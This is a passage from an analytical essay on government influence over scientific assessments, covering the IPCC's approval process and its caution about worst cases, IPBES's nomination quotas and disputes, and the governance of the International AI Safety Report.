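However, the effect is small. The United States and Saudi Arabia took the same side on 14 of the 574 statements and opposite sides on 22. For the countries furthest apart at the UN, the predicted score is 0.37 higher on the least certain findings than on the most certain. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, an increase of that size would mean about two fewer disagreements across all 574 statements. Hai calls this estimate noisy, the result "only suggestive" and the evidence for his hypotheses "mixed". He had also expected large polluters and low-emission countries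 to argue more over uncertain findings, but found no sign of it.

The scores also do not show directly that rivals weakened the science together. If two opponents stop arguing about a statement and say nothing, their score rises from −100 to 0, even though they have not cooperated. The scores do not record whether a proposed change would have weakened or strengthened a finding. The analysis also includes all pairs of countries, and most are not pairs of large polluters. Perhaps opponents argue less about uncertain findings because these are less useful in negotiations. Hai's theory is plausible, and the 1990 meeting fits it, but his figures support only the claim that countries opposed to each other at the UN clash slightly less over uncertain findings.

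### The case for approval

The approval process leaves the full chapters intact, which is one defence of it, and in 2014 the income groups did stay in the chapters. But journalists and negotiators usually quote the summary, according to research that Hai cites. The delegates had also removed the references that would have led readers to the right chapters.

Authors can also refuse a change that the evidence doesn't support. At a 1995 meeting on the physical science, the head of the Saudi delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, objected to text that a smaller group had agreed without his delegation. The lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper. Al Sabban told him that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". No other country supported the objection, and Saudi Arabia withdrew it when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

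This protection works better against false statements than against omissions. Authors can say that a proposed sentence contradicts their chapter, and delegates will find it hard to insist on it. Authors can't make that objection to a deletion, because it adds no new statement. If enough governments want a passage removed, the authors may only be able to threaten to resign or publish it elsewhere, as in 2014.

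Governments sometimes have the better argument. Another 1995 summary included estimates of the value of a human life that were higher for people in developed countries. Developing countries refused to accept this, and the IPCC needed an extra session to finish the text. Economists can explain how they calculate such values, but whether to use them to add up the damage from climate change is partly an ethical question, on which economists have no special authority.

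Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, describes a study that found the summaries amplified scientific claims rather than weakening them, and did so more in the last three assessments than in the first three. Authors write the drafts, so the amplification could come from them and not from the delegates.

Approval is also meant to give governments ownership of the findings, but that requires a text they can agree on. A recent UN report on the environment came out without a summary endorsed by governments, after the United States, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia opposed its conclusions and the scientists refused to change them. According to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, Britain responded on behalf of 28 other countries that "science is not negotiable".

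## Why IPCC reports have been cautious about worst cases

The best-documented example of an IPCC report playing down a severe but unlikely outcome is the 2007 forecast of sea-level rise. Although delegates cut material from the mitigation summaries, here the scientists themselves left out the worst case before delegates met to approve the text.

### The ice missing from the 2007 forecast

If the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up, sea level would rise 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. The IPCC's 2001 report judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could shrink after that. New observations then showed parts of it changing much faster than computer models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many others began to doubt the models' forecasts.

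*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options open to the scientists who wrote the 2007 report. They could use the models anyway, with a warning. They could publish estimates from several simpler methods side by side, although much of that work had not yet been peer reviewed. They could present their figure as a probable minimum. They chose the fourth option, which was to make no forecast of changes in how fast the ice flows into the sea. They calculated how much the sea would rise as warming water expanded and as glaciers and the surfaces of the ice sheets melted, then added a small amount for ice flow continuing at its recent rate.

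The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The report noted that this range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" and that there was "no consensus" on how large such changes might be, but many readers remembered only the numbers. The low end of the range also looks odd, because 0.18 metres in a century is 1.8 millimetres a year, and satellites had measured 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Soon after the report came out, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

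O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to reconstruct the decision to drop the forecast. Curry (2012) reprinted long extracts from their study in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. The IPCC authors agreed that the new data were the main reason for the decision. But the IPCC had also formed new writing teams and reorganised the report, which made the disagreement harder to handle.

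Other IPCC authors published a range when they disagreed. Those who wrote about climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, showed the full spread of plausible values. Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change, gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its level of confidence.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer suggest that the sea-level authors could have done the same. Oppenheimer was not a neutral observer. *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process* (Peck, 2007) reports that he was an IPCC lead author and had criticised in *Science* how the panel handled uncertainty. But Curry, who has her own objections to how the IPCC seeks consensus, reached a similar view. She found no "shenanigans" by the scientists and would have preferred them to publish every plausible scenario.

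### What governments did in 2007

Governments had some indirect influence on the decision, because they had accepted the report's outline in 2003 and nominated many of its authors. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer conclude that the selection of authors affected the outcome, but they do not report that any government chose people for their views on ice. The authors they interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

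At the approval session in Paris in January and February 2007, delegates sent the temperature and sea-level projections to a contact group, according to IISD's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007). One of the group's chairs came from the Bahamas, which is highly vulnerable to rising seas. Newspapers were already reporting an upper limit of about 58 centimetres from early drafts, so the delegates do not seem to have lowered it.

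On other passages, some governments pressed for stronger warnings and others for weaker ones. Germany persuaded the meeting to delete a statement that made the recent rise in sea level look normal by saying that the sea had risen about as fast in other ten-year periods since 1950. China and Saudi Arabia opposed a comparison showing that human activities had probably contributed at least five times as much to warming as changes in the sun. The delegates could not agree, and late on the last night they removed the comparison.

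Governments approved Working Group II's summary two months later. If they had simply refused to accept worst cases, that group would have had the same trouble with its ice-sheet estimate. Who wrote each group's text and how they dealt with disagreement better explain the difference.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues, who include all three authors of the ice-sheet study, think the 2007 forecast is part of a pattern. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, because their profession values restraint and distrusts emotion. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Their main evidence is a set of comparisons between IPCC reports and later observations or research:

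| Subject | IPCC report | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 2001: a rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature | 2001: a range of projections | A rise of 0.33°C in the 16 years from 1990, in the upper part of the range |
| Temperature | 1990: a median projection | Less warming than projected |
| Arctic summer sea ice | 2007: a decline simulated by climate models | A much faster decline, with record lows in 2007 and 2012 |
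| Hurricanes | 2007: intense storms likely to increase | A 2010 expert review broadly agreed, in slightly weaker terms |

The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

Scientists who warn too strongly can face harsh public criticism. In February 1992, NASA scientists said that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they had expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

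They also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate scientists' best guesses were often worse than the ones in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought the reports had all underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He attributed this partly to the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer over the 1995 report.

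Brysse and colleagues doubt that outside attacks are the whole explanation, because the fiercest came from the United States and IPCC authors come from all over the world. They give the example of geologists who resisted the theory that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry or government had anything at stake. Some preferred a gradual explanation largely because a sudden catastrophe seemed unscientific.

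The evidence for this thesis is suggestive but limited. Brysse and colleagues looked at only a few forecasts over short periods, and some of the studies they cite used much of the same data. The 1990 temperature forecast was too high. A forecast can also be too low for reasons unrelated to scientists' temperament. If the models lack a process such as rapid ice flow, bolder authors using them would make the same mistake. Shanklin's remark is more relevant because it concerns a gap between what scientists believed and what they published, but it is one ozone specialist's impression.

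O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024), in *Inside the IPCC*, write that each round of IPCC reports has been more certain and more alarming than the last. If the earlier reports had been neither too cautious nor too alarming, one would expect some later ones to be more reassuring. But the planet also kept warming between reports, so this trend is also weak evidence that the earlier reports were too cautious.

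Counting the certainty terms in a report also can't show whether it is too cautious. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted them in the physical science report of the fifth assessment. They found that the average confidence level was "medium" and called the tone "remarkably conservative". But medium confidence is too cautious only if the evidence justified more.

### Caution from seeking consensus

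Patt (1997), in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*, attributes this caution to assessors' need for consensus. People tend either to ignore very small probabilities or to exaggerate them, so some members of a group will want to treat the collapse of an ice sheet as a major threat, while others will think that even discussing it gives the idea too much credit. Patt argued that a group that needs consensus will therefore avoid such risks, which could also make the whole report controversial. An adviser working for a single client does not have these problems and should explain the risk in detail if it is relevant at all.

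Patt tested this on 38 climate assessments published between 1981 and 1997. He recorded whether each gave no, limited or detailed attention to the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and he controlled for length and year. The results supported his theory, although the sample was small and he had to classify the assessments himself.

Patt's consensus group included reports by both the US National Research Council and the IPCC. Governments do not approve the council's reports line by line, so if he is right, taking governments out of the IPCC would not be enough to get worst cases into its reports.

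Scientists who must reach consensus can still address very uncertain outcomes. O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues (2011) found in *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* that scientists assessing the ozone layer had developed new ways to combine what they knew about such outcomes when they had no adequate models, while those assessing the ice sheet had made little progress of this kind.

### How often the reports discuss high warming

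Florian Jehn, Luke Kemp and colleagues searched the text of IPCC reports for mentions of different levels of warming. In 2021 they reported that warming of 3°C or more received much less attention than its likelihood would justify. A second study in 2022 found that the reports' focus had shifted over time towards lower temperatures. The same year, Kemp and another group of researchers argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists pay dangerously little attention to catastrophic outcomes, including the collapse of societies and human extinction, and proposed an IPCC special report on the subject.

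Governments probably contributed to this shift. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they set goals of limiting warming to well below 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C, and they asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C. This gave researchers good reason to study those temperatures. Since the IPCC assesses existing research rather than doing its own, gaps in the literature carry over into its reports. Governments can therefore draw attention away from worst cases unintentionally and without changing any drafts.

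But the number of mentions is a poor measure of caution. One clear warning about 4°C in a summary could matter more than a hundred references to 1.5°C in the chapters. How much attention 3°C deserves also depends on how likely it is, which changes with the outlook for emissions.

### Worst cases in the sixth assessment

The IPCC has since become more willing to describe extreme outcomes. In her chapter on uncertainty in De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC (2022, Part IV), O'Reilly notes that new guidance after the 2007 report encouraged authors to describe the full range of possible outcomes, including unlikely extremes.

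The sixth assessment's 2021 summary on physical science gives main projections for sea-level rise by 2100 of 0.28 to 1.01 metres, depending on emissions. It adds that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 cannot be ruled out, because so much about the ice sheets is uncertain. These higher figures are given with low confidence and no probability.

The IPCC calls such possibilities "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The definition covers both events whose probability is low and events whose probability is not well known. The difference matters to planners, who can work out how high to build a wall against a flood with a known 1% chance of happening, but not against one whose chance is unknown. The term "low-likelihood" suggests that the probability is known to be low, so some readers may be reassured even when the probability is not well known.

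Even the word "unlikely" can mislead readers. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive terms for the same probability, in eight experiments with 4,150 people. People who read the negative terms thought that scientists agreed less about the outcome and that the forecast had less evidence behind it. Gilliver (2025) reports that the participants were UK residents.

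Governments approved the 2021 summary line by line, so approval does not necessarily keep worst cases out. But O'Reilly's account of the session suggests how approval might discourage them. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "dominant" because it was not in the IPCC's calibrated language, and regularly urged delegates to delete statements that the authors could not quantify or at least clarify. Worst cases are especially vulnerable to this demand because often nobody can quantify them. Germany argued instead that statements of fact need no certainty label. O'Reilly thinks authors now use more certainty language partly because they expect governments to ask for it.

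Including a worst case can also be a mistake. In 2024 a Dartmouth study challenged an extreme ice-sheet projection that the IPCC had included, and found that a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century was highly unlikely, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024). Morlighem, one of the study's scientists, told SciTechDaily that planners often look at high-end projections when they consider building sea walls or moving people away from the coast. An exaggerated worst case could therefore lead them to move people from their homes unnecessarily. He stressed that all his team's projections still showed the ice sheet retreating rapidly.

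### Do the summaries exaggerate?

Pielke cites *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) as evidence of amplified claims. The study first compares the IPCC's technical summaries with its shorter, less detailed summaries for policymakers, then compares the summaries for policymakers with coverage in ten major American and British news outlets. Three AI language models scored a total of about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from the six assessments published between 1990 and 2023.

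According to Pielke, the models scored each pair from −2 to +2, with positive scores for claims that emphasised the severe end of the source's range more. Suppose a technical summary forecasts a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres. A summary for policymakers would score 0 if it repeated the range, but would get a positive score if it mentioned only "up to 0.59 metres", even though that figure is correct.

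Between the technical summary and the summary for policymakers, the average shift was 4% to 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment. A 13% shift is an average score of 0.26, equivalent to about a quarter of the claims moving up one point and the rest staying the same. News coverage added another 5% to 9%. The claims stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges, and almost none of the shift came from picking out worst-case emissions scenarios. Scores from all three models shifted in the same direction, though the models may rate the severity of wording in the same way.

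Pielke argues that the study by Galiani and colleagues "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings, and he names Brysse and colleagues as proponents of that idea. But Brysse and colleagues describe the bias as unintended. They also compared IPCC forecasts mainly with what later happened, whereas Galiani and colleagues compared one IPCC text with another. A summary can emphasise the top of a range that is itself too low. This seems to have happened in the 2007 assessment, which had the largest upward shift of the six and left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level range. The evidence that Brysse and colleagues cite includes Pielke's own 2008 research, which found that the sea had risen faster than two of three earlier IPCC reports had forecast.

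The study does count against the broader thesis that scientists avoid drama at every stage of their work, and against the common belief that summaries for policymakers always water down the science. It is weaker evidence about governments' influence, because delegates may have toned down drafts that leaned even further towards the severe end, or they may have added to the shift. The study would probably miss any findings they deleted, because a deleted claim has no match in the final summary.

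## IPBES: quotas for government nominees and disputes over whose knowledge counts

IPBES, the biodiversity panel, is the only one of these bodies with a numerical limit on authors nominated by anyone other than a government. It also publishes who nominated each author, information that Crippa and Bayer could not get for the IPCC. IPBES should therefore be the best place to study whether government nominees write differently from other experts, but studies of its experts have so far counted the two groups without comparing what they wrote.

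### The 20% limit

The IPBES procedures only cap organisations' candidates, at 20%, so a team made up entirely of government nominees would comply. People often describe the rule as a split of 80% government nominees and 20% others, as IPBES does in its own guide. The cap covers chairs, lead authors and review editors. It does not cover contributing authors, whom a chapter's authors ask to write a specific part and who, according to IPBES (2025), need no nomination.

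Governments agreed on the limit in December 2013. *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* (Timpte, Montana and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a compromise between governments that wanted full control over nominations and governments that wanted a completely open process. Robert Watson, who had lost the IPCC chair in 2002, led the negotiations. He later became chair of IPBES and said that governments were better placed than non-governmental organisations to recommend experts. After the first rounds of selection, the secretariat suggested revising the rule, but governments did not reopen it.

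The selectors have not followed the quota strictly. Timpte and colleagues counted 1,021 experts chosen in 2014 and 2015, of whom governments had nominated 761 and 147 organisations had nominated the other 260, or about 25%. But organisations had made 416 of the 1,106 nominations in the first round, or 38%. If their candidates also got a quarter of the places in that round, about one in five succeeded, compared with more than one in three government nominees.

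Organisations' candidates also seldom get the senior posts. *Pollination assessment experts*, IPBES's author list for its first thematic assessment, shows them in 14 of the 42 lead author positions but only one of the 21 posts as chair or coordinating lead author. One assessment is a small sample, and IPBES has since let an organisation's nominee co-chair a larger one.

The two groups are also less distinct than the rule implies. Five of those 15 organisational nominees came from state research institutes in Indonesia and South Africa. When Future Earth (2016) invited scientists to apply through it for a later assessment, it encouraged them to get a nomination from their country as well. An expert IPBES lists under an organisation may therefore also have had their government's support.

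IPBES posts its drafts, the comments on them and the authors' replies, so a researcher could repeat Crippa and Bayer's analysis and check whether a government's nominees respond more favourably to its comments than authors from the same country whom an organisation nominated. Because chapter teams answer comments together, the test would compare teams rather than individuals.

### Who gets nominated

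The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which chooses the authors, has 25 members. Only governments can propose candidates. Each of the five UN regions then nominates five people, and the member governments elect them, normally by consensus. Under the rules, members serve for their personal expertise and do not represent their region.

Some regions have nominated so few people that the other regions had little choice, and a government's nomination nearly decided who got a seat. Montana and Borie (2015), in *IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise*, report that Eastern European governments proposed only six people for their five seats in 2013. Asia-Pacific governments could not agree on five names that year, so they nominated ten, in two groups that took turns. In December 2017, about six weeks before the extended deadline for nominations to the next panel, ESP's *Extended deadline to nominate members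 IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel* (2017) reported three candidates from Asia-Pacific and four from Eastern Europe.

Montana and Borie compared the panel of 2013 with the one that replaced it in 2015. The number of women rose from seven to nine and the number of social scientists from two to four, while the number of economists stayed at two. The six social scientists and economists on the 2015 panel all came from the Eastern European group and the group of Western European and other states. On the first panel, the people responsible for indigenous and local knowledge were natural scientists who had worked with local communities. The balance of disciplines has not changed much since 2015. In its May 2025 list of panel members, IPBES (2025) gives sociology, economics, political science or philosophy as a field for only four of the 25.

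The authors are similar. Timpte and colleagues had the most complete data for a round in 2014, when the panel chose 153 people from 635 nominees to plan the regional assessments and one on land degradation:

| | Share of nominees | Share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 84% | 80% |
| Economists | 7% | 9% |
| Other social scientists | 4% | 4% |
| Women | 28% | 39% |

Timpte and colleagues attribute the shortage of social scientists mainly to the nominations, because the panel can only choose from the names it receives. This explains part of the shortage, but 4% of 635 is about 25 people, and the panel chose about six of them. It raised the share of women by 11 percentage points from the same list, so it could probably have chosen more social scientists if it had given them the same priority. The panel may have passed over some of them because it also had to balance regions.

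Western countries, including Australia and New Zealand, supplied 34% of the experts chosen in 2014 and 2015, and Eastern Europe supplied 10%. Ten countries accounted for 42% of the successful government nominees. France had 46, and 22 countries had one each. Nominations by organisations would not necessarily have corrected this imbalance, since ten of the 14 organisations that placed the most experts had their headquarters in Western Europe. Organisations may have nominated a larger share of women, however. Women made up 22% of government nominees by the secretariat's count and about 30% of all nominees in the first round, though the two figures cover different periods.

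The way governments find candidates probably disadvantages social scientists. Montana and Borie point out that a candidate for the panel has to hear about the call through government channels, and her government has to see her as an expert on biodiversity. An anthropologist who studies fishing communities might meet neither condition. Experts from rich countries also usually have to find their own travel money, which is easier at a large environmental research institute than in a small university department.

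It is harder to show that the shortage changed what the reports say. Timpte and colleagues warn that it could make them less useful. IDDRI, a French policy institute, raised the possibility that questions needing social science might remain "stifled" because IPBES belongs to governments. Both concerns are plausible, but neither source identifies a finding that a more balanced team would have written differently. Adding social scientists might also not be enough. *Participation and inclusiveness in the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*, a review of research on IPBES, concludes that the platform's pursuit of consensus limits how much diversity it can accommodate, whoever takes part.

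### From "ecosystem services" to "nature's contributions to people"

IPBES has argued almost from the start about its central concept, "ecosystem services", which is also part of its name. The term means the benefits that people get from nature, such as clean water, timber or the pollination of crops. Supporters like it because it shows finance ministries that destroying a forest has a cost. Critics think it makes nature sound like a service provider and encourages people to put a price on everything. Montana and Borie note that experts interpret the idea very differently, and that some want to promote the valuation of services while others look for alternatives.

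Bolivia raised one of the strongest objections when IPBES was negotiating its conceptual framework in 2013. It argued that the language of services treated nature as a commodity, and it wanted the text to recognise "Mother Earth". The framework that governments adopted that December included both vocabularies. The pollination assessment's *Summary for policymakers* (Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues, 2016) calls pollination a "regulating ecosystem service" and mentions "nature's gifts to people" in the same sentence. By April 2018, IPBES was using a new term, "nature's contributions to people", in its guidance for authors (IPBES, 2018).

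In 2018, the ecologist Sandra Díaz and a group of IPBES experts argued in *Science* for the new term "nature's contributions to people". They wrote that research on ecosystem services had relied mostly on ecology and economics, and had neglected the other social sciences and the knowledge of indigenous peoples. Their term also covers nature's harmful effects on people, such as disease. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, objected that the older research had always included culture and that Díaz and her colleagues had caricatured it.

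The pollination summary gives Braat some support. It estimates that animal pollination adds between $235 billion and $577 billion a year to the market value of crops, but it also reports that bees appear in sacred passages in all the major religions and that pollinators matter to people's identity and heritage. Only the first sounds much like a service, yet the summary included all of them while still using the old term. Broadening the subject therefore did not require a new name, though the change may have made such findings look less like an afterthought.

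Nomination doesn't explain this dispute well. According to IPBES's *Global assessment Experts*, Brazil and Germany nominated two of the three co-chairs of the 2019 global assessment, and Future Earth, a non-government body, nominated the third, Díaz, a leading advocate of the new term. But Bolivia, a member government, had pushed in much the same direction, and IPBES changed its vocabulary while natural scientists still dominated its teams.

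### Pesticide company scientists on the pollination assessment

In 2014 IPBES announced the experts for its pollination assessment. Two of them worked for pesticide makers, Christian Maus at Bayer and Helen Thompson at Syngenta. Both companies sold neonicotinoids, insecticides that many scientists suspected of harming bees.

CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association, nominated both of them for the places open to organisations' nominees. No government had nominated either, so a rule that admitted only government nominees would have kept them out unless a government had been willing to put them forward. Opening nominations to organisations also opens them to companies with money at stake, though critics of government nomination sometimes assume that the alternative is independent scientists.

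*Publishing*, a letter to *Nature* in December 2014 (Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs, 2014), called for rules on authorship. Larigauderie (2015), the IPBES executive secretary, replied in *Pollinator assessment*. The secretariat had also said in a note, summarised by IISD (2014), that peer review and the involvement of relevant experts would guard against bias. Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in January 2015, after the panel had chosen the authors. Not everyone objected to the two appointments. Some experts thought industry scientists had useful knowledge, and others hoped they would spread the findings inside their companies.

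Maus co-wrote the introductory chapter with ten others. Thompson's position was more sensitive, because she and nine others wrote the chapter on the causes of pollinator decline, which covers pesticides. Readers can't tell which sentences either of them wrote. Neither was among the ten people who drafted the summary for policymakers, although two of Thompson's co-authors were.

The summary's passage on pesticides is cautious about some effects and firm about others:

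| Question | What the approved summary says |
|---|---|
| Do insecticides harm pollinators in controlled experiments? | Yes, with a broad range of lethal and sublethal effects |
| Do they cause harm at the doses found in fields? | The few available studies conflict |
| Do neonicotinoids harm wild pollinators in the field? | A recent study found effects on survival and reproduction |
| Do they harm colonies of managed honey bees? | The evidence conflicts |
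| How can people reduce exposure? | Use less pesticide, control pests in other ways and apply pesticides more carefully |

A pesticide manufacturer would have liked the second and fourth answers, but not the third or fifth. The summary also lists policies to reduce overall pesticide use among the options, and says that most countries' risk assessments for genetically modified crops do not adequately cover indirect effects on pollinators. If the two company scientists were trying to protect their employers' products, they had limited success.

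Duperray, Hrabanski and Oubenal (2017), in *First thematic assessment on pollination*, nonetheless argue that IPBES's procedures and its selection of experts toned down the controversy over pesticides. The summary does list pesticides among many threats, including land use, invasive species, disease and climate change. It gives neonicotinoids a few sentences in a paragraph about pesticides in general. But governments had asked for an assessment of pollinators and food production, and the other threats are real. A narrower mandate would have produced a sharper text on pesticides regardless of which experts wrote it.

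Governments approved the summary in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–28 February 2016* (2016), the line-by-line negotiations were constructive, although some had expected them to be far more politically charged.

### Approval sessions in 2024 and 2026

The sessions have since become harder. In December 2024, governments met in Windhoek, Namibia, to approve two summaries at once. Participants found the meeting "unprecedentedly challenging", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024). Petersmann (2025), who attended as a writer for the Bulletin, describes the meeting in *Science or politics first*.

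The "nexus" assessment, about how biodiversity, water, food, health and climate change affect one another, was the more difficult text. Delegates spent twice the planned time on it. The passages on food caused the most trouble because findings about farming methods, the food trade and clearing land for agriculture crossed some countries' "red lines". Petersmann thinks the authors protected the text's scientific integrity, but many participants complained that the added caveats made its findings less clear.

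Delegates also argued about whether to put climate change in the title. The published title names only biodiversity, water, food and health, although the report also covers climate change. Governments had already described the assessment in terms of those four subjects when they approved its scope in 2021, so delegates who wanted to keep climate change out of the title only had to resist a change. Petersmann sees this as part of a wider preference among some governments for keeping climate and biodiversity separate.

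The second text, on transformative change, looked more provocative because it traces biodiversity loss to economic and political inequality and to domination over nature and people, but the working group got through it fairly smoothly. At the final plenary, however, one delegation insisted on amendments. Its only member could not attend two working groups at once. That was a fair complaint about how IPBES had organised the meeting, and small delegations often face the same problem at the IPCC. But because approval requires consensus, one delegate could reopen wording that the others had spent a week agreeing on. Many participants said afterwards that this damaged trust in the scientists and in the process.

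In February 2026 governments approved a summary on business and biodiversity in Manchester, shortly after the United States announced its withdrawal. Its authors had already dealt with more than 6,000 review comments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) lists the passages that delegates disputed but does not identify each country's position. Delegates disagreed about references to human rights and to the consent of indigenous peoples, about figures showing which industries receive environmentally harmful finance, and about how trade-distorting subsidies affect developing countries.

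Another dispute concerned how much responsibility businesses have for their effects on nature, and whether society should decide this. The published key message kept the basic claim that all businesses have a responsibility to address these effects. A second disputed message now says that the conditions in which businesses operate are "not always compatible" with a just and sustainable future. Almost anyone could accept this, since it claims only that the conditions are sometimes incompatible with such a future. Without the draft wording, one can't tell whether delegates weakened the sentence or the authors wrote it that way.

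Some unwelcome ideas remained in the summary after governments approved it. According to IISD's *IPBES launches business and biodiversity assessment*, the summary mentions "degrowth" and "postgrowth" among alternative economic models, and some participants hoped that their inclusion in an approved text would help make such ideas respectable.

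## The International AI Safety Report and its government-nominated advisers

Government nominees comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but they do not write the text, choose the writers or approve the final version. Governments cannot hold up the report until they accept its wording, as they can with an IPBES summary. The report has come out three times since 2024, and the United States withdrew its support before the third edition appeared.

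### How Britain set up the report

The project began at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how 28 countries and the European Union joined Britain's plan for a report on the state of the science. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. On 1 February 2024, it announced the advisory panel and published rules for the report. It said the rules drew on good practice at the IPCC and similar bodies.

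The resemblance to the IPCC is limited. Under the UK government's rules, Bengio has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the "wording in the final version". The secretariat is based in what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The secretariat advises Bengio on whom to appoint, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Britain also has its own nominee on the panel, so it is more closely involved in producing the text than any other government.

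Bengio wrote in the first two editions that Britain's agreement to "complete independence" for the writers had been important to him. There is no public evidence that Britain broke this promise, but an official's private suggestion about which expert to invite would leave no public record.

Pouget and colleagues criticise Britain for setting the procedures unilaterally. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page for the first full edition, the chair and the panel agreed them. Both accounts can be true if the panel accepted rules that Britain had already drafted, which seems likely, since Britain announced the panel and the rules together. Two of the critics also worked on the report. Claire Dennis, one of the critique's two lead authors, is listed among the secretariat's staff in the January 2025 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng, another co-author, helped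 write all three editions.

### What a panel member can do

The panel meets at least twice for each report. Its members comment on drafts, and Bengio and the secretariat try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Under the rules, the writers do not have to answer comments, and nobody has to publish them. The rules formally applied only to the interim and first full editions, but the UK government still mentioned the option of printing dissenting views in July 2025, after work on the second full edition had begun.

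The panel's advice can still influence the report. In the foreword to his *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (the interim edition of May 2024), Bengio thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope", which it did before commenting on the full draft. If a nominee persuaded the writers to drop a topic at that stage, nobody could discover it by comparing drafts.

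### Who the nominees are

The UK government's list from July 2025 names 31 people and shows two vacancies, for Australia and the Philippines. Their job titles suggest these groups:

| Type of nominee | Number | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Officials of national governments and agencies, including science advisers | 15 | Britain, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United States |
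| Professors | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea |
| Heads of research or innovation centres | 4 | Germany, Indonesia, Rwanda, Spain |
| Officials of international organisations | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| Members of government advisory bodies | 2 | Netherlands, Ukraine |
| Company executives | 2 | Japan, Mexico |

The list gives South Korea's nominee the same job title as Nigeria's, evidently by mistake. The interim edition describes him as a professor at Seoul National University. Nobody on the list has the title of head of a national AI safety institute.

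More than half of the nominees are officials, a far larger share than among those who wrote the IPCC's 2022 mitigation report. Some are lawyers or administrators rather than AI researchers, but officials can pass on experts' views. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, the deputy head of the national research funder, told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that he had worked as a conduit for Irish AI experts, and he named three academics. Job titles therefore understate the expertise behind the comments and make it harder to tell whether a comment reflects a ministry's interests or a professor's.

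### The United States leaves and China stays

The first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, lists nominees from 30 countries. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists nominees from 29. The only difference between the two lists of countries is that the second omits the United States.

The American government still had a seat in July 2025, six months into the Trump administration, when the British list named Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer. The published 2026 edition does not list the American government, although Bengio has said that it commented on earlier versions before declining to back the final one.

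Its reasons are unclear. It may have objected to something in the text, though readers have no way of knowing what, or it may have been pulling out of international bodies generally, as it did with the IPCC and IPBES a month before the report appeared. The second explanation seems more likely. The administration had also shown little enthusiasm for AI safety. Axios (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

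The United States no longer has a nominee on the report's advisory panel. Its absence is easy to miss in the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues write of nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". That is correct, since the panel includes nominees from 29 countries and three organisations. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), describes the report as "backed by" the panel, yet the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The organisers want the credibility of both government support and independence, which are hard to claim together.

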